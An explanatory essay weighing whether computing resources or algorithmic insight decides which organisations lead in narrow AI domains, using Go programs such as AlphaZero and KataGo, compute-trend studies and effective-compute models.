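# Computing Resources or Algorithmic Insight: What Decides Which Organisations Lead in Narrow AI Domains

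## The question, and how game-playing programs are trained and rated

In artificial intelligence, a narrow domain is one bounded task with its own measure of success, such as playing Go, forecasting the weather or predicting the shape a protein folds into. The organisation with the best result in a domain at any given time is often a large company with many chips. Observers disagree about how much of its lead the chips explain. Some credit computing power and data, while others credit a scientific idea that rivals lacked. Still others think hardware and ideas determine different outcomes, such as who succeeds first, how strong the result is and how soon everyone else catches up.

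The game of Go illustrates the disagreement. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaZero to superhuman strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that the main training run took about 41 TPU-years, where a TPU-year is one year of work by a TPU, a chip Google designed for neural networks. In 2019 KataGo, a program that David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street had begun as a personal project, overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training on graphics processors. No match between KataGo and AlphaZero itself has been reported.

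Some readers will conclude that a clever method beats greater computing power. Others will answer that only an organisation with vast computing resources could have got there first, since Wu started from a method that DeepMind had already found, tested and published. Both can be right, because whether a better method can beat more computing power is a separate question from who could have got there first.

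### Three questions that people run together

The improvement in Go programs from one decade to the next has depended on both new algorithms and faster hardware. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, describes how Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining all of them, made Go programs much stronger from 2006 but did not bring them near the level of the world champions. Neural networks had a reputation for being too slow and too inaccurate for games until graphics processors became powerful enough to make them practical. DeepMind then combined neural networks with tree search in AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

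Factors that all competitors share can't explain why one organisation's program beats another's at a given date, which is a separate question from why programs improve over time. If chips become ten times cheaper for everybody, every program may improve while the ranking stays the same. Cheaper chips would then explain nearly all of the progress over time but none of the gap between competitors. The same is true of a method that everyone has read about.

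The first organisation to reach a result pays for the failed attempts without knowing whether success is possible. A follower knows that it is, and usually has a paper to work from, sometimes code and trained networks as well. Following can therefore become much cheaper. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on sabbatical says that what once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He gives part of the credit to language models that write code. His figure is good evidence of how fast a lead shrinks, but poor evidence of what DeepMind needed to be first.

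### Compute, data, engineering and insight

*Compute* is the amount of calculation, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chip-time such as GPU-hours. Training compute is used to build a system, and test-time compute is used to run it. Published figures for the compute used in AlphaZero's Go training differ about ninefold. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives 34 hours with 5,000 TPUs generating games, or about 19 TPU-years. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives 13 days on the same number of chips, or about 178 TPU-years. Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years falls in between and corresponds to three days. The two DeepMind papers appear to describe different runs, since the program passed the 2016 AlphaGo after 8 hours in one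 and after 30 in the other, so both figures may be correct.

The chips also differ, so the figures of 41 and 1.4 are not directly comparable. DeepMind's 2018 paper likens a first-generation TPU to an Nvidia Titan V graphics card in speed at running networks, but adds that the designs are not directly comparable. KataGo trained on a different Nvidia chip, the V100. Wu avoided this problem by counting network evaluations, weighted by the size of the network. On that measure, KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo.

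*Data* means the examples a system learns from. The first AlphaGo began with games by human experts. Its successors learned from self-play, in which the program plays against itself, so more chips produce more data. Knowledge of a game can also substitute for data. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the meaning of the position, so AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, turned each position into eight. AlphaZero did not use this method because the same program also had to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where it does not work. AlphaZero still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero after the same number of training steps. A count of training positions alone would not show whether they came from human games, self-play or the symmetry of the board.

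*Engineering* is skill in making known methods run fast and reliably. From outside it looks like a better method, since both give more playing strength per chip. Researchers try to separate the two with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the loss. Wu ran six, and the speed-ups they implied multiply to about 9, compared with a total speed-up of about 50. He suspects that the ablation runs were too short to show the full value of his techniques, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. He could not check this, because he would have had to reproduce a rival's setup of thousands of chips. It is therefore unsettled how much of the remaining difference, which is more than fivefold, comes from better methods and how much from engineering. Plaat attributes many of the field's famous advances, including AlphaGo, to experiment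 and engineering, and says theorists are still trying to explain them.

*Insight* is a method or design choice that gives better results from the same compute and data and that rivals do not yet have. Learning Go from only self-play and tree search was an insight in 2017, but it had stopped being one by 2019 because several groups had copied it.

Finding algorithmic insights also takes compute. Wu recalls in Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that he soon had a collection of ideas, each of which needed at least part of a real self-play training run to test properly. An organisation with a hundred times as many chips can test many more such ideas in a month, and the ones that work are then counted as insights.

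### How AlphaZero learns

Leela Zero (a volunteer project), ELF OpenGo and KataGo all use versions of AlphaZero's training loop. The loop starts with a neural network whose settings are random, and it uses no outside knowledge of the game except its rules.

The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the game's result for the player whose turn it is. One evaluation takes little computation, but larger networks need more. In Wu's approximation, the computation grows with the number of layers and with the square of their width, so a network twice as wide needs four times as much per evaluation.

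**Tree search improves on the proposal.** Before each move the program runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations, and at each position on the way it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. With k = 1 and 100 visits to a position, a move with P = 0.4 that has already had 60 of those visits gets a bonus of about 0.07, while an untried move with P = 0.05 gets 0.5. The search will soon try the second move, and will rarely return to it if the result is poor. When the walk reaches a position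 that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the Q of every move along the path.

After 800 simulations, the visit counts form a new set of move probabilities, written π. These are normally better than the network's own probabilities, because the network evaluates the position only once, while the search also examines what follows from each candidate move. Producing π takes about 800 times as much computation.

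**Self-play turns searches into training data.** The program plays both sides and picks each move at random in proportion to the move's visit count in the search, with some added noise so that it tries unfamiliar lines. It records the game's result, z, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Every position in the game becomes a training example, paired with the search's probabilities and the final result.

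Self-play accounts for most of the computation in training. A Go game of 200 moves needs about 160,000 network evaluations, and the 2017 run produced 21 million games, so at that length the total would be more than three trillion evaluations. Facebook AI (2019), which released 20 million self-play games from its own rebuilt version of the system, called self-play the most hardware-intensive part of training.

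**The network learns from the games.** Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. For example, if the network gave a move 10% and the search spent half its visits there, training pushes the 10% upwards. The third penalises large settings, and c controls the strength of that penalty. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly three billion positions in total. DeepMind used 64 second-generation TPUs for this training and 5,000 older ones to generate games.

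The improved network then guides the next games. Its better proposals make the search stronger, the stronger search gives the network better targets, and the loop repeats. Jang, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes this as moving the work of the search into the network, until the network can play strongly without search.

One weakness of the loop can be reduced with a better idea instead of more hardware. The search supplies a detailed target at every move, but the game's result supplies only a single win or loss, so the network needs many games to learn which stones decided it. Wu had KataGo also predict who would own each point of the board at the end and what the score would be. When a player loses a group of stones, the network then gets a correction at exactly those points. When he removed these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

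After training, the program still searches ahead before every move of a match. In its 2018 matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won the match, and it also beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero did not necessarily use less compute, because each of its positions required a pass through a large neural network, and Stockfish's evaluations were far simpler. The two programs also cannot run efficiently on the same chips. Some chess followers thought Stockfish had run on a poor machine in the earlier 2017 match, and ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* described a TPU as hard to quantify.

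### Elo ratings

To compare methods one needs a measure of strength, and in games that is usually Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players gives their expected score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

For a player with a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

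The formula also runs backwards, from results to ratings. KataGo won 239 of 400 games in one of its matches with ELF OpenGo, just under 60%, and Wu converts this to a lead of 69 points, give or take 36. (Anyone who looks up the formula in the 2017 AlphaZero paper will find the natural exponential where the power of ten should be. Taken literally, that version would make 100 points worth only 56%. It is probably a slip of notation, and Wu's conversion fits the power of ten.)

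Rating points do not mean the same thing in every game. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won nearly all the games that had a winner, but its overall score was 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points. In shogi, where draws are rare, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Silver and colleagues warn that draws compress the rating scale in top-level chess.

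A rating also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. AlphaZero's training curves come from games played at one second per move, and a program that gains more than its rivals from extra thinking time would look better in slower games. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. Wu rated KataGo in two separate tournaments and cautions against comparing ratings from one with ratings from the other.

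### Effective compute

With a fixed level of strength to aim at, one can put a number on a method. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a method needs to reach that level. If the old method needs 50 units and the new one needs 1, the new method is 50 times as efficient, which is roughly what Wu found for KataGo at the strength of ELF OpenGo. *Effective compute* then combines the method with the hardware:

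E = A × C

where C is the compute a group actually has and A is the efficiency of its method relative to some reference. Let a large laboratory have C = 1 and use the reference method, so that A = 1 and E = 1. A small group has a tenth of the hardware but a method 20 times as efficient. Its effective compute is 20 × 0.1 = 2, twice that of the laboratory, and it should have the stronger program.

The formula also applies to growth. If a group doubles its hardware in a year and finds methods that halve the compute needed to reach a given playing strength, its effective compute quadruples. In principle, researchers can therefore divide progress into a share from hardware and a share from methods.

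The multiplier A has a value only if both methods can reach the chosen level. Chess programs built on older forms of Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those built on conventional search. If no realistic budget would have closed that gap, no multiplier can describe it.

The larger worry is that A assumes a method's gain is the same at every scale. Someone may measure the small group's method on short, small runs, find the factor of 20, and multiply the group's compute by it. If the gain shrinks to 5 on runs of the size that matters, effective compute is 0.5 and the large laboratory is ahead after all. Gains can also grow with scale, in which case small experiments would underestimate the method. KataGo's first training run gave some reason for concern. Wu estimated that it needed 30 to 100 times less compute than Leela Zero up to moderate or strong amateur play, but only about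 5 times less at roughly professional strength. His revised paper traced part of the larger early advantage to bugs in the opening stretch of Leela Zero's training, so it is hard to tell from those two programs alone how much of the decline was due to scale.

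## The case that computing power and data decide

In the formula for effective compute, doubling the hardware has the same effect as doubling the efficiency of the method. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that hardware matters more in the long run, because general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' knowledge of a problem. People who credit compute usually start from this essay, but Sutton discusses only methods, not whether the organisations with the most compute win.

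### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a program that can use it gets better without any new knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case giving a program human knowledge of its domain would be one of the few ways to improve it.

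A program could in principle combine built-in human knowledge with methods that exploit more computation. Sutton thinks the two compete in practice, because time spent on one is lost to the other and researchers become attached to their approach. Built-in knowledge also complicates a program and makes it harder to scale up. He therefore expects that in field after field, human knowledge will help at first, progress will level off, and the breakthrough will come from people who scale up search and learning, the two techniques that seem to him able to use unlimited computation.

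He gives four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In Go, twenty years later, large-scale search and self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge irrelevant. In speech recognition, methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost a 1970s competition to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, while modern neural networks learn what to look for and perform much better.

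*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay. The belief goes further than Sutton does. He calls for methods that keep improving with more computation, and researchers have to find those methods.

### From methods to organisations

Sutton's main cause, the falling price of computation, benefits all competitors alike, so it can't explain why one of them leads. The conclusion that the best-equipped organisation wins also depends on methods spreading quickly and hardware not doing so. If every competitor reads the same papers, their efficiency, A in E = A × C, soon becomes similar, and their ranking follows their compute, C.

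Methods often spread quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that in October 2026 the best model anyone could download scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This delay is imperfect evidence of how fast methods spread, because the developers of downloadable models also have large computing budgets, so it reflects hardware as well as methods.

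CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that a few research centres with extremely large compute budgets could come to control the best technology and leave fewer opportunities for other researchers. But Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, although those laboratories' share is growing. Anyone with enough money can therefore rent chips, but few organisations have both the budget to rent thousands of them and an owner willing to spend it on a narrow domain such as Go.

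OpenAI had no patron like Google, so it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for compute, according to the writer Gwern Branwen, whom the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes in his notes on Sutton's essay. Branwen describes this as a bet that simple methods would become powerful if OpenAI made them large enough.

### The trend OpenAI measured in 2018

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, roughly the historical pace for chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. They attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and to organisations willing to pay for them.

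OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, at the head of the essay, begins with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its creators trained it on two graphics cards in under a week, using about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁰ operations.) AlphaGo Zero, at the other end of the chart, used 300,000 times as much, or roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. Among the other systems that Amodei and Hernandez worked through in their appendix, Google's translation system used the most, at 79 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times that amount, so the steepness of the trend owed a lot to this one Go program.

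AlphaGo Zero could use so much hardware because thousands of chips can play separate games at the same time. OpenAI notes that between 2014 and 2016, diminishing returns from splitting training data across chips limited the value of larger runs. Money alone would not have been enough for a run of this size in 2015, because someone first had to find a method that could make use of the hardware.

The appendix also lists important results that needed little compute. The original transformer took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, nearly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. Someone who thinks compute decides who leads can accept this, because every rival can use a published discovery, and the rivals with the most chips can do the most with it.

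Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) later measured a slower trend in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected data on 123 systems, compared with 15 in the original analysis, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They think Amodei and Hernandez had mixed ordinary systems with far larger ones, which big corporations began to train in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. Compute for the larger systems doubled only about every ten months. They also cite a finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used just 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues decided by intuition which systems belonged with the larger ones, and they are not confident that the division is real.

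Several people predicted that growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. The 2019 essay *On AI and Compute* reports researcher Ryan Carey's argument that even companies as large as Google or Amazon could not keep up the 2018 pace for more than about two and a half years. He was right about that pace. CSET went further in 2022 and suggested that a general slowdown might already have begun, but this has not happened for language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If both figures describe the same models, cheaper computation accounts for only about a 1.4-fold increase a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. That is good evidence that money separates the largest training runs from the others, though it doesn't show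 that the largest run in a narrow domain produces the best system.

### Would someone else have solved Go?

If computing power decides which organisation leads, then without the winner, another organisation with similar resources would soon have reached the same result. In March 2016, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire wrote in the comments on his AlphaGo blog post, *Artificial intelligence is mostly a matter of engineering?*, that without DeepMind's team, Facebook would probably have solved Go in the next year or two. About 20 people had built AlphaGo in two years, using mostly standard techniques and a lot of expensive hardware. He also pointed out that a single graphics processor was by then several hundred times as fast as Deep Blue.

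One commenter replied that the breakthrough was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom had made to work for Go in 2006, and that without it all of Google's computers would have achieved very little. That may well be true, but it does not answer Lemire, because Facebook could read Coulom's work as easily as DeepMind could. DeepMind's advantage more plausibly came from how it combined tree search with neural networks, an insight that Lemire himself called non-obvious, though not entirely counter-intuitive.

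Nobody can now test the claim. Facebook did later rebuild AlphaZero, but by then it had DeepMind's papers to work from.

### Data, and buying it with compute

Data can protect a lead even when the method is public and the chips can be rented. OpenAI notes that the production version of Google's translation system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version. A rival could have copied the network and bought the same 96 graphics processors but would still have lacked Google's translated sentences.

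In Go, self-play largely removed the advantage of holding more data, because programs no longer depended on human games, which are limited in number and quality. *On AI and Compute* cites an estimate that a person would need about 300 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero played before it beat its predecessor. A group with more chips can generate those games sooner, so having more data now depends on having more compute.

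Computing power can supply training examples when a computer can both produce a situation and determine the outcome. Board games are ideal, and some scientific problems also qualify. For *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) used a physics simulator to generate 400,000 sequences of solid objects colliding. When the examples have to come from customers or laboratory measurements, whoever holds the records keeps the advantage.

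Compute can also make limited data go further. Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one whose design guarantees that rotating, reflecting or moving a scene changes the prediction in the same way. The ordinary network did worse with few examples, but it nearly caught up when they trained it on altered copies of the same scenes for enough passes through the data. Total training compute was the same in each case, so repeated training on old examples took the place of new ones.

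### The objection that human knowledge remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. Image-recognition networks owe much of their success to convolution, a design that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People built this ability in, and Brooks estimates that making a network learn it would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton mentions that modern networks keep convolution, which is hard to reconcile with his advice, a few paragraphs later, to stop building in simple ideas about space and symmetry.

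Brooks also thinks that learning from data only shifts the human work, since people still choose the network's design and collect and label the examples. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit because it had not learned that stop signs are red. Brooks thinks that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

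These are good objections to the idea that scale makes human ingenuity unnecessary, but they give much less support to the idea that small organisations can compete. Brooks complains that only very large companies can now pay for the necessary computation, which amounts to saying that computing resources decide which organisations lead. He adds that chips are improving more slowly. If so, researchers would have to spend more to get extra compute, which would favour rich organisations even further.

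Nielsen's notes weaken Sutton's chess example. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One concerned rooks behind a pawn that might soon make a capture, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. General methods may win "ultimately", as Sutton says, but that doesn't help a laboratory choose a method for the next five years.

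Some problems may be solvable only with built-in knowledge. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid. Cranmer says the problem is nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but workable for networks with the right symmetries built in. He suspects that learning without those symmetries takes exponentially more data and compute. If he is right, no realistic budget can make up for leaving them out. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and named protein folding among the fields that had advanced this way. He thinks Sutton's lesson applies better where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

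### Does scale overtake built-in structure?

Sutton's defenders can respond with an example from protein folding itself. While building AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, DeepMind found that the network did not need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out. In *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) describe this as part of a wider trend in molecular research and give practical reasons for it: networks with exact symmetries are often harder to train, and their specialised operations run slowly on chips designed for large matrix multiplications.

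The direct experiments mostly favour built-in symmetry. In the collision study, the symmetric network was ahead at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and by a similar factor each time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and found that the advantage grew with compute. They described the error L by

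L = F × C^(−γ)

where C is training compute, F is a constant for each method, and γ measures how fast the error falls. If two methods have the same γ, the ratio between their errors never changes. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger γ for the networks with more symmetry. To take invented values, with γ = 0.2 a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 37%, and with γ = 0.3 it cuts the error by 50%. More hardware would then make the insight more valuable.

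Both experiments were small. The largest budget in the collision study was about 0.1 petaflop/s-days, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only networks that fitted on a single graphics processor, so the curves could still cross at larger scales. Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and reject any general rule for or against building symmetry into models. The dispute matters less for who leads, because these symmetries are published and any competitor can use them.

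### What the view predicts

If computing power and data determine which organisation leads, the one that spends the most on a domain should have the best system. Total wealth is a poor predictor, because a company can own a million chips and use none of them for chess. Small groups would then lead only in domains that richer organisations ignore, or where the small groups have data that nobody else can get.

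If computing power decides who leads, followers should need roughly as much compute as the leader used, even after reading the leader's paper. Their costs should then fall only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $1.4 million in five years. A follower who succeeds much sooner on a budget that small must have had a better method or better engineering. DeepMind's programs fit this prediction poorly. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute.

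## The case that insight decides, and the view that each decides something different

The argument that insight decides who leads is stronger when a method's advantage keeps growing as the goal gets harder. Its supporters also cite savings like AlphaZero's eightfold cut in compute, but such a saving is weak evidence because a rival with eight times the hardware can match it.

### When no budget is large enough

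Suppose a program's strength rises in equal steps. With an old method, the compute required grows exponentially, doubling with each step, so reaching step n takes 2ⁿ units. With a new method, it grows only polynomially, and reaching step n takes 100 × n² units.

| Step | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 22,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40,000 |
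| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 90,000 |

A laboratory with 100 million units of computing and the old method gets to step 26, while a small group with 1 million units and the new method gets to step 100. Even with a hundred times as many units, the laboratory would only reach step 33 using the old method.

The new method is 26 times as efficient as the old one at step 20 and nearly 12,000 times as efficient at step 30, so no single multiplier describes the gain. It is worse than the old method on any budget below about 20,000 units, so researchers who compared the two in small experiments would pick the wrong one.

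A new method can need far less compute than an old one even if the compute it needs still grows exponentially with the number of times the error is halved. In the formula for error used earlier, L = F × C^(−γ), halving the error takes 32 times as much compute when γ = 0.2 and about 10 times as much when γ = 0.3. Five halvings take about 34 million times the original compute when γ = 0.2 and about 100,000 times when γ = 0.3.

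Today's leading methods look more like the old method in the table. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and that steady progress from exponentially growing resources is typical of brute force. This pattern leaves room for a much better method but doesn't show that one exists. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls it a central open question whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale at all.

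### Scaling up as a discovery

A method that improves with more computation, the kind Sutton recommends, can take decades to develop. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker describes how long this took for neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the procedure that trains these networks, by 1963 and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But ordinary processors pass data to and from memory through a single channel, which makes them poorly suited to the matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Networks with many layers became practical only when researchers in the 2000s began to train them on graphics chips designed for video games.

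Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. In a paper a year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The history gives some support to both sides. Convolution and backpropagation existed for decades before suitable hardware did, so hardware explains much of the timing. It doesn't explain why AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition by more than ten percentage points. AlexNet's creators used these existing techniques on two graphics cards that any serious competitor could have bought, because they had seen that a deep network on such cards would work.

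An idea that doesn't suit existing chips is much harder for a small group to pursue. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and TPUs. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so an outsider with such an idea may never be able to show that it works. When general-purpose chips were improving quickly, chess was one of the few narrow tasks for which companies paid for special machines, because beating a human champion brought prestige.

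In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that a network's design also limits what more compute can achieve. Training minimises average error, so rare patterns in the data have little influence on it. Small networks already learn the common patterns, and a larger network mostly helps with the rare ones. She concludes that better designs and training techniques determine the "rate of return" on each unit of compute. In effect, she thinks the multiplier A matters most in E = A × C.

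### Similar money, different results

Hooker gives examples of small language models beating much larger ones. If compute decided who leads, this should be rare, and organisations with similar budgets should get similar results. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network), clearly outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also reports that the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years on one public leaderboard.

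These examples show more about progress over time than about differences between organisations, since the winning models are newer and Meta is one of the richest companies in the field. Having fewer parameters also doesn't mean that a model used less training compute, because its developer can train it on far more text. Some small models learn from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, so part of their skill comes from compute that someone else paid for.

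Hooker goes further in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, reliably predict only a model's error on text like its training data, not its performance on practical tasks. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her view that less reliable gains from compute make computer scientists' work "interesting again". She also has a commercial interest in this being true, because she leads Adaption Labs, which aims to build efficient AI, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*.

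The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less pessimistic about scaling. It finds that the relationship between compute and performance has held while models grew a millionfold in size, but warns that the pattern could still break down. It agrees with Hooker that technical gains need not bring practical ones, noting that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

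DAWNBench, a contest Stanford opened in October 2017, offers a cleaner comparison on a single narrow task. Teams had to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as quickly and cheaply as they could. The first entry took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later fast.ai, a small research group, did it in 30 minutes for $14. Part of that saving came from newer chips and discounted rentals. But training time also fell on the same hardware, a single Google TPU, from twelve and a half hours to under three. Google's own team achieved the last halving of that time by adopting techniques that fast.ai had published.

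Google had designed the chip and could afford as many as it wanted, but it still had something to learn from fast.ai. However, fast.ai's main techniques were all already known, so most of its advantage came from engineering. The rules also favoured low spending, and a contest judged only on accuracy might have had a different winner.

### How long an insight stays private

Google caught up with fast.ai within months, which is the main difficulty for the view that insight decides who leads. If rivals can copy an idea that quickly, its owner gets a short lead and then competes on budget again. To stay ahead through insight alone, an organisation has to keep finding new ideas or keep the ones it has secret.

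AI developers have become more secretive about their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think algorithmic advances now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies and rivals who discover the same thing independently. These routes are slower than publication, but they don't require the developer's consent.

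Whether a small group can keep finding new ideas depends on how predictable research is. If most ideas that look promising work, a few clever people with a few chips can do well. If most fail, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most experiments.

### Who is first, and who ends up strongest

A third view is that insight decides who gets a result first, compute decides how strong the result becomes, and publication decides how long the lead lasts.

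Suppose a large laboratory has 1,000 units of compute and a small group has 10. If both use the same method, the laboratory has a hundred times the group's effective compute. If the group finds a method that is 200 times as efficient and keeps it private, its effective compute rises to 200 × 10 = 2,000, against the laboratory's 1,000, and it should get the result first. If the group then publishes the method and the laboratory adopts it, the laboratory's effective compute rises to 200,000, which is again a hundred times the group's.

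The small group could win only because its private gain was larger than the hundredfold gap in budgets. A fiftyfold gain, about what Wu measured for KataGo, would have left it with half the laboratory's effective compute. On this view, small groups should come first mainly in domains where nobody spends much, or where someone finds an unusually large improvement.

### The access effect and the performance effect

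Pilz and colleagues examine what happens when an improvement reaches everyone. They describe a system's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either kind of progress has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a higher level, including for the organisation with the largest budget.

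To see both effects at once, suppose that one unit of effective compute gives an Elo rating of zero and every tenfold increase adds 200 points. The laboratory still has 1,000 units and the small group 10, but this time both get the same tenfold gain in efficiency.

| | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (1,000 units) | 600 | 800 |
| Small group (10 units) | 200 | 400 |

A rating of 600 used to take 1,000 units and now takes 100. If ten other organisations have 100 units each, the number that can reach 600 rises from one to eleven. But the laboratory is still 400 points ahead of the small group and should still score about 91% against it. The lead therefore seems to disappear when an observer counts the programs that reach 600, even though match results show no change at the top.

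The access effect can be fast. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months and that chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, so an organisation with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in a little over three and a half years. By then the leader, on an unchanged budget, would have made the same hundredfold gain.

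In this model, the largest investor always reaches a new level first because everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues recognise that some improvements stay private, but expect these to help large investors most, since they can hire leading researchers and design their own chips. If so, the organisations with the most compute will often have the best ideas too, and the small group with a private 200-fold gain would be a rare exception.

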